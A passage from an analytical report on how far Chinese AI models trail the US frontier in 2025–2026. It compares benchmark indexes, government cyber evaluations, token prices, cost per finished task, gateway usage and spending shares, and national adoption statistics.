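In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 came within the margin of error of xAI's Grok 4. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. A monthly test like the one proposed for 2030 might have counted the two countries as level if it had fallen within those 13 days. Over the next four months Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a new flagship, all scoring between 144.9 and 146.5, while the US frontier gained about three and a half points. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, reached a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier.

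The last row shows how much the gap depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind on 20 April. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only three months behind the frontier on average, or about seven points. Its average lag for Chinese models is seven months. The open-weight figure is lower because it includes American models such as Llama, and because the Chinese average goes back to 2023, when Chinese developers were furthest from the frontier.

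### Stanford's 2.7% gap

Stanford's April 2026 AI Index report concluded that China appeared to have "nearly erased" the US lead. Its main evidence on performance was the Arena ratings. According to Rogelberg, the gap had fallen to 39 points by March, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leading the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 2.7%.

A 39-point lead means users preferred Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time, down from roughly 85% for GPT-4 in 2023. In ordinary conversation, most people would now struggle to tell Opus 4.6 and its rival apart. The 2.7% figure means nothing on its own because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink it to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes.

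Votes on short conversations are also weak evidence of how models perform on difficult tasks. In the same month, Kimi K2.5 was 9.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. Its score was about a point above Grok 4's from July 2025 and nearly two points below GPT-5's from August, so it was roughly seven months behind. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in May. The nearly closed gap in the Stanford report and CAISI's eight-month gap could both be accurate, because they measure different things.

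### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several groups tested it, so it shows how far the lag for a single model can vary.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | US model at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, v4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
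| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its figures in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, and a few simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. It regards the networks as weaker evidence because there are so few of them. In the institute's own unpublished tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

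The institute warned against assuming that this would continue. GLM-5.2 matched models released in November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Counting the lag back to February accurately describes where GLM-5.2 stood, but matching the April models is a harder step, and the lag in doing so could be a good deal longer than four months.

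Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests on the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro had in April, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The gap was smaller on the public SWE-Bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The mathematics tests were again too easy to separate the models.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the US lead was gone

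Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). It was one point ahead of Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) also ranked Kimi K3 second on a private benchmark of long office projects, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

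Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by claiming that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It noted that US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead, and suggested that this lead had collapsed. Its evidence came mostly from Arena, where Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Kimi K3 also placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at a 40% lower price.

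Those results were real, but they were the most favourable available. On the ECI, as the previous section described, the same model was four to five months behind. It was also well behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest US models did so in six or seven. The two institutes called their assessment preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking score from only one benchmark.

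Some US companies were also closing in on the leaders. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By 17 July, two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, and two US companies, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), had joined them.

Axios added that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might restore some of the US lead, and both came out soon afterwards. By 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. ABC News reported in mid-September that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had been third for only a few weeks, had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Kimi K3 had not become worse since July, but a lag measured in months would have grown by about two over that period simply because time had passed.

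### Narrow and wide gaps in the autumn of 2026

The evidence from September onwards is more contradictory than that from any earlier period. In a report on 5 October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best US model on LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The Business Times of Singapore reported that the gap was a record low, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

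Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. That is a gap of 28%, calculated in the same way as Lea's 3%.

New models account for some of the difference. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after Lea's report, and in mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Artificial Analysis index. The two indexes also test different things. LiveBench consists mostly of questions, puzzles and short tasks, and near the top of such a test a gap of a few points can reflect a large difference between models. Measured from a perfect score, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's model. The 3% figure also covers only the best Chinese model, and just three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

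Artificial Analysis, meanwhile, had changed its tests several times during the year. The next table follows the index through those changes.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading US model | Leading Chinese open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | before v4.1 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | v4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | v4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
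| Late November | v5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

Some of these movements come only from changes in the tests. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 were six points apart in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). After the change to v4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 55 and Kimi K2.6 at 43, doubling the gap to 12 points although neither model had changed.

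Other changes in the gap come from new releases. GLM-5.2 came out on the same day as the June ranking and scored 51, which cut the gap with Fable 5 from 16 points to nine. Kimi K3 then cut it to three. The gap also depends on which models are available. Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable on 16 June, and the gap with Opus 4.8, the best US model people could use, was 12 points instead of 16.

In September Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% and added harder coding tasks. The version used for the November scores combines nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For one benchmark in the science part, it uses only the 40 hardest of 70 problems. A test of factual knowledge now deducts marks for made-up answers, and Tom's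 Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on it.

On many of these tests, which together carry about half the total weight, failing one check of the wrong kind can also make a model fail the whole task. This widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose each task has ten checks and a model must pass them all. A model that passes 95% of checks will complete about 60% of tasks, while one that passes 90% will complete only about 35%.

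Nobody can say exactly how much of the 18-point gap comes from the new tests, because that would require scoring July's models on the November version and November's models on the July version. The June change suggests that tests can easily account for six points. They probably don't account for all of the rest, because many strong US models came out in those months.

### Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3

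Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, used the Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability, to compare Z.ai's August release, GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, matching where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. CAISI had also called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Tom's Hardware also cited a report by Epoch, which it described as putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in "intelligence". Epoch's comparison was with the closed frontier as a whole and covered only hacking, so the gap in general ability may be different.

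Other measurements from the same weeks gave mixed results. Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. So GLM-5.3 was near the top on coding, while Chinese and other open-weight models were more than half a year behind on hacking and visual reasoning.

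### Is the lag in months shrinking?

The best case for a shrinking lag came from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Its report used data up to 1 September 2026 and drew on work by METR, a research group that measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models.

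If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level with closed ones after about eleven months, in the summer of 2027, and then overtake them. Their lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and they gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed models each month. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The bigger problem is that the doubling rates come from fitting lines to a handful of models released at irregular intervals. A few strong Chinese releases in the summer would steepen the open-weight line, and a few strong US releases in the autumn would undo that.

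Epoch's estimates of the gap for open-weight models hardly changed, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In hacking, UK AISI found that the gap narrowed clearly up to June 2026. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months in October could mean that it then widened again, but the two groups used different tests, so their results don't form a single trend.

The 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index in November is harder to convert into months. The best US score rose from 55 to 63 between late April and early August, or a little over two points a month. At that rate, 18 points would be about eight months, but this is only a rough guide because a point on the November version may not equal one on the summer version. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag might reach up to nine months.

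A US model ranked first on every broad index in this section at each date. The only measures on which Chinese models beat the best US models tested were narrower ones, such as Arena's ranking for front-end coding and SMT 2025, the mathematics test on which Kimi K2 Thinking finished just ahead of GPT-5. Chinese models were closer to US models in 2026 than in 2023 on Arena, the only measure here that covers both years. The size of the gap depends on the index. Claims that China has nearly caught up rely on Arena, LiveBench and a few weeks in July on the Artificial Analysis index. Claims that it is half a year or more behind rely on the ECI at some dates, CAISI's overall scores, hacking tests and the newest version of the Artificial Analysis index.

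Timing may also explain part of the wide gap in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just released new flagships, and Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed some releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. If Z.ai releases a strong GLM model in the first months of 2027, the gap could shrink as suddenly as it did in June and July. If the delays continue, the lag will grow by a month for every month that Chinese companies release nothing better.

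## When is a model that is months behind good enough?

A lag of several months matters more for some jobs than for others. Once a model does a job reliably, as in the earlier example of checking invoices, extra ability adds little. When several models are good enough, a buyer can choose between them on price, speed and control, meaning the freedom to adapt the model and run it on the buyer's own computers. Chinese models could therefore stay eight months behind at the frontier and still become about as useful as American ones for most ordinary work. Axios made this argument in July, writing that Kimi K3 did not have to be the world's best model to upend the market.

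### How a fixed lag can matter less and less

Suppose two countries' models both gain a quarter of a unit of ability a month, and the follower stays eight months, or two units, behind. Under the formula from item response theory, σ(θ − δ), the follower's odds of solving any task are then always about a seventh of the leader's. The table applies the formula to a routine task (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 7), with the leader starting at an ability of 1.

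| Date | Routine task: leader | Routine task: follower | Hard task: leader | Hard task: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| One year later | 98% | 88% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Two years later | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50% | 12% |

The difference between the leader's and the follower's models shrinks from 46 percentage points to less than one on the routine task, but grows from almost nothing to 38 points on the hard task. A buyer who needs the routine task done correctly 85% of the time can use the leader's model after three months and the follower's after eleven. From then on, the buyer has little reason to pay extra for the leader's model.

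Trend lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* show the same split. Chinese models were on course to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to everyday work, but never on the ECI. The lines date from the week of Kimi K3's release, China's best moment of the year, and the 18-point gap in November makes the 2027 date doubtful.

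### Prices

Developers charge by the token, with separate prices for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). They charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. An agent reads the history of its own work again at every step, so most of its input is cached. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search scanned financial records, used these list prices in dollars per million tokens:

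| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| OpenAI Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.30 | 0.007 | 1.20 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

On average, DeepSeek's model read 13.6 million cached tokens (10 cents) and 125,000 new ones (4 cents) per attempt, and wrote 101,000 (12 cents), for a total of about 25 cents after rounding. Kimi K3 processed fewer than half as many tokens but cost $2.55 per attempt.

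Chinese models are not always cheaper. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), when Kimi K3 came out in July, it cost roughly half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Kimi K3. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that American companies released a wave of cheaper models in response to Chinese competition.

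Cost comparisons also depend heavily on which American model the tester picks. To compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI looked for US models that did not perform significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. Uncached input cost more than twice as much with V4 Pro ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), but cached input cost a fifth as much and output was 23% cheaper.

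The UK's AI Security Institute compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic flagship with similar hacking ability. On tasks that both solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 a task and V4 Pro 28 cents, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). GLM-5.2 cost about $6 and Opus 4.6 about $15.

CAISI's comparison is more relevant to most buyers, because someone who doesn't need a flagship can also buy a small American model. The saving from choosing a Chinese model is therefore often modest. The result was still an improvement for DeepSeek, whose models had cost more to use than comparable American ones in CAISI's September 2025 comparison. One of those American models was 35% cheaper on average.

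### The cost of a finished job

A cheap model that often fails may need several attempts. If each attempt costs m for the model and k for a person to check the result, and the model succeeds with probability p, a finished job costs on average

(m + k) / p.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the checker spots every failure.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks in June. It also recorded harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person. The last two columns apply the formula to these results, first assuming that checking is free and then that each check costs $5.

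| Model | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects | Cost per task | Cost per finished task | With $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | $0.36 | $5.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 | $0.025 | $5.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 12.8% | $0.017 | $0.020 | $5.96 |

If checking is free, DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about an eighteenth as much as Anthropic's Fable 5, even counting the extra attempts V4 Pro needs. But Fable 5 becomes cheaper than V4 Pro once each check costs about $2.10, and cheaper than Kimi K2.6 at about $3, roughly the cost of a few minutes of an office worker's time. Software can often check code automatically, so cheap models suit coding better than work that a person has to check.

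Some mistakes, such as harmful side effects, can't be fixed by trying again. Fable 5 costs 34 cents more per task than V4 Pro but causes harmful side effects on 11 fewer tasks per hundred. If each of those mistakes costs more than about $3 to fix, Fable 5 is cheaper overall. Compared with Kimi K2.6, the threshold is about $7.

WorkBench also shows how much the price limit matters in a test of useful performance like the one proposed for 2030. With a limit of 2.2 cents per task, the best model was Chinese. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, was over that limit at 3.4 cents and completed only 75% of the tasks. With a limit of 36 cents, Fable 5 won easily. Price cuts since June may have changed the result at the lower limit.

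More expensive models don't always do better. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) had coding agents create 3D objects, scenes and interactive worlds in 145 tasks. Sol had the highest score, 66, at about $1 a task. Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 64 at $5.58, and Opus scored 62 at $21.17. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek's scored 57 at 45 cents or slightly more (its usage records were incomplete), and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 56 at $1.54. Their strongest competitor on these tasks was therefore Sol, a mid-priced American model.

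### Work that rewards the best model

A weaker model's chance of success falls quickly as tasks get longer, and retrying doesn't help much once that chance is close to zero. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and another 98%. On a 20-step job they succeed 90% and 67% of the time, so the weaker model might be worth using if it is cheaper. On a 200-step job they succeed 37% and 2% of the time, and the weaker model would need more than 50 attempts on average. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their success rates fall less steeply.

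Tests of agents do show very wide gaps on some work. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of 180 tasks that test spatial abilities, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 85.6% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 43.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 23.9%. DeepSeek's model cost only $1.11 a task, but it wrote 618,000 tokens per task, 60 times as many as Astra's 10,300. Writing that much more usually takes longer, so a model with a low price per token can be slow.

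*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) measures progress on long computer tasks. Running the whole benchmark cost about $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, or $19 and $838 per solved task. This implies that Hy4 solved about 15 tasks and Astra about 36, so each additional solved task cost roughly $1,400. That would be a good price if the task would take an engineer several days, but far too much if it would take two hours. Kimi K3 solved noticeably fewer tasks than the best models but came close on several. It joined the set of best-value models when near misses counted as passes, so it might be good enough for a company with staff to finish the work.

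In hacking, the value of a model depends partly on what the other side has. A defender who uses the best model can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker's model can exploit them. According to The Decoder, UK AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, while the best US models did so in about half. But against a poorly defended network, a model that costs a few dollars to run may be enough, and attackers can run many copies of it.

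The argument for using frontier models in AI research is that better models help build their successors. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. If that continued for two or three years, models could do work that takes people months or years, and whoever had them first would gain a huge advantage. A country that is behind overall may still be strong at particular research tasks. The same article put Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at optimising low-level code for AI chips, work that speeds up experiments.

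Buyers' threshold for a good enough model also rises over time, because people give better models more ambitious work. Vercel runs a gateway that gives software teams access to models from many developers. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that requests to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to K2.5. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, more than half of requests for language models went to models less than two months old by Vercel's November report, up from under three in ten. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 attracted more spending than any other model in October, its first full month.

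This evidence for rising thresholds is weaker than it looks. New models are often cheaper as well as better, so a team may switch only to save money. The gateway also makes switching unusually easy.

### What customers pay for

If most work had a low threshold, customers would move both their work and their spending to cheap models. On Vercel's gateway, their work has moved much faster than their spending. The July figures for open-weight models are Vercel's and cover four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The last column is the average price of a closed model's token divided by that of an open-weight model's, calculated from the shares.

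| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price ÷ open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | over 9 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| September | 71% | 23% | 8 |

Customers still paid about eight times as much per token for closed models in September. The premium per job is probably smaller, because cheap models often use many more tokens to do the same work. For the same reason, the 71% share of tokens overstates how much of the work open-weight models do.

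The rise in the share of spending from under 4% to 23% is better evidence for convergence. Vercel says the July jump came from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and almost none of it from DeepSeek's cheap tokens. Those two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's and took work that had mostly gone to closed models.

Vercel infers that buyers first decide how good a model the task needs, then choose by price among the models that are good enough. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending. After Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price per token of Fable 5, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. But in September, GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models within two days, despite costing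 twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some customers will pay almost any price for the best model, but many others leave it as soon as a cheaper one is good enough.

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway was still 64% in August. Vercel's November report put it at about 32%, half its December level, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to 15%. Vercel sometimes revises its figures when its methods change, so the fall may not be as sudden as it seems.

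The split is similar on OpenRouter, a comparable service, where open-weight models account for about 60% of tokens and 26% of spending, according to Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026). Tunguz (2026) calculated that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of those models had about 77% of the frontier's performance and cost 2.5% as much as Fable 5.

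However, customers of these platforms are not typical. Many are start-ups that can change models with one line of code. In the spring, YipitData (2026) found that large companies buying through cloud providers still strongly preferred premium models, and that the prices they paid had barely changed since January.

Companies looking for savings may switch to Chinese models, but they may also choose cheaper American ones. ifeng's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026) cites CNBC's report that the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars within months. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* describes businesses that realised they didn't always need the most advanced models, and OpenAI gained many of them with cheaper ones. Among some 120,000 companies using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, Anthropic's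 share of the spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September.

Some buyers care more about control than price. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded. Customers of closed models do face that risk. In June, an export-control suspension made Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks. Its volume on Vercel's gateway soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it there in July were new to it.

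### Price war and profits

Chinese developers have to finance expensive training runs while selling some of the cheapest tokens in the world. The Business Times of Singapore reported in October that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast that China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. He thought low margins and a price war might prevent any company from gaining an edge in a domestic market with more than 1,100 large language models. ByteDance's Doubao was earning the most among the chatbot apps, but DeepSeek and Tencent still gave theirs away. Lea thought the industry would become profitable only if weaker competitors left the market and the rest priced more sensibly.

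Open weights also make it harder to earn money abroad, because any company with enough hardware can sell access to the model. Walker found that US-based hosts served 44% of OpenRouter's tokens on Chinese-built models. That traffic counts towards China's share of usage, but the developer may earn nothing from it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in late November that six Chinese models had processed more than half the platform's weekly tokens, but Chinese companies were struggling to turn the lead into revenue because foreign models were still strong at high-value work.

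One way out is to charge more. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, from Chinese state media, quotes an analyst who says DeepSeek raised the prices of its newest flagships significantly in mid-August. DeepSeek's usage kept growing, though much of that growth came from the cheaper V4.1 Flash. Moonshot never sold Kimi K3 as a bargain, and the spending figures for July suggest customers will pay for a strong Chinese model. But a Chinese company that charges as much as OpenAI charges for Sol loses its price advantage and needs a model that is just as good.

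Growth might solve the problem for a few companies. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. At that rate, it would reach about $3.4 billion in 2030. Investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, so they were betting on much faster growth.

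## Which country uses AI more widely, and can wide use make up for weaker models?

Firms and households can gain from cheap AI even if the developers who sell it lose money. Many observers think China already leads in putting AI to use. A November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in Russian by Minval Politika, cites Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister and China specialist, who said in October that China was far ahead in using AI. The essay disagrees and argues that the United States has the decisive advantage.

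The evidence doesn't fully support the view that either country uses AI more widely. China has more AI users, installs more robots and supplies many of the open-weight models that other countries build on. But American firms have far more of the ordinary business software that makes AI easy to adopt, and a larger share of Americans than of Chinese people seems to have used AI in 2025.

### How many people use AI

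Microsoft estimates that 26.3% of Americans and 15.4% of Chinese people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the period measured, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymous activity from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts them for people who use other devices.

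THE Journal published those figures in February 2026, but they seem to describe the first half of 2025, because they put the United Arab Emirates at 59.4%, and the country had reached 64% by the second half of that year, according to Technology Magazine's *Microsoft*. The US share had risen to 31.3% by the first quarter of 2026, against a world average of 17.8%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). China's 15.4% is not comparable with that newer US figure, because China's share has probably risen too.

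The United States builds most of the best models but ranked only 21st in the world in AI use, at 31.3%.

China's figure is also one of the least certain. Microsoft warns that its coverage of parts of China is limited, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). China has close to a billion people of working age, so 15.4% would be about 150 million users. But ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had about 380 million monthly users in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That is more than the population of the United States and about 27% of China's.

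A year or more of growth explains part of the difference, and a count of monthly users can include the same person twice. But Microsoft probably also missed many Chinese users. The share of people who use AI may now be about as high in China as in the United States.

These figures count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with it all day. A survey in six countries in April 2024 found that only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT daily, and that many people had used such tools just once or twice. Use has grown a lot since then, but a count of users still doesn't show how much they get out of AI.

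### Firms, robots and patents

The figures for firms are worse. More than 30% of China's large manufacturers have adopted AI, according to a Beijing conference reported by the state newspaper Global Times and relayed by the Italian site L'Antidiplomatico in *La scommessa di Pechino sull’“AI Plus”*. The Chinese search company Baidu says 81% of Chinese firms already use AI agents in their core production and management, according to OhmyNews' Korean article *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*.

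These two figures are hard to reconcile. Large manufacturers usually adopt new technology before small firms do, so 81% of all firms is implausible if only 30% of large manufacturers use any AI. Baidu also sells AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in high adoption figures. And "adopted" could mean one camera that checks parts for scratches or a system that runs the whole plant. American surveys use different questions. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses of all sizes whether they have used AI in the past two weeks.

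In mid-March 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard counted active copies of OpenClaw, a free program for building personal assistants that carry out tasks on a computer. It found 85,000 in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to CFR's *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Relative to population, use was higher in the United States, at about 144 copies per million people compared with 61 in China, though journalists took the larger Chinese total as a sign of enthusiasm there. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the craze in China soon faded because of security flaws and disappointing results.

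China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. Its factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But China has many times more factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. Most industrial robots weld, lift or paint by following a fixed program, so these counts mostly measure automation rather than the use of AI. Chinese companies had also developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot, according to a figure given at the Beijing conference, but that doesn't show how many of the robots are at work.

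Patents are a poor measure of adoption because they record inventions, not their use. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that China has more AI patents and the United States has more influential ones. For years, Chinese local governments also paid applicants to file patents, which inflated China's count.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of how widely AI is used. A research team affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum expected AI investment to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2026 and less than 0.4 points to China's, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The difference comes from data centre construction, which adds to growth even if hardly anyone later uses the data centres. A clerk who saves an hour a day with a free chatbot may add nothing to these figures.

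### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models handled about 69% of the tokens processed by the 50 most popular models on OpenRouter in late October 2026, according to OhmyNews. They had also handled at least 30% of the tokens used by US companies on the platform every week since early February. These figures overstate how much of the world's AI work Chinese models do because, as the previous section explained, cheap models use many tokens and the platform's customers are not typical.

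Download counts have a similar problem, because one company's servers can download the same file thousands of times. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 derivatives, which are versions that other people have adapted. The derivatives are better evidence of use because someone had to do some work to make each one.

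The most convincing evidence is what governments have chosen to build on. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples:

- Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, is built on DeepSeek V3, as its configuration files showed. Japan's national AI programme paid part of the cost.
- Another model from the same programme, by the Japanese lab Abeja, is built on Qwen.
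- Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen.

Both countries are rich and have close ties to the United States, so some countries that can afford other models also use Chinese open-weight ones.

Price explains some of this demand, but it may matter more to developers than to people using chatbots. RAND (2026) concluded that neither price, foreign-language support nor diplomacy meaningfully explained which country's models people around the world used. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use free versions and never see the difference. Developers, however, pay for every token. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers as choosing models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency.

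It is less clear what China gains from this. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire suggests that such an organization could ration Chinese models as well as spread them. But China can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. It could only withhold later models, and that threat is weak while users can switch to an American, European or older Chinese model. China's influence over technical standards may last longer, since developers who have built their tools around Qwen may not want to rebuild them.

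### What AI Plus would count

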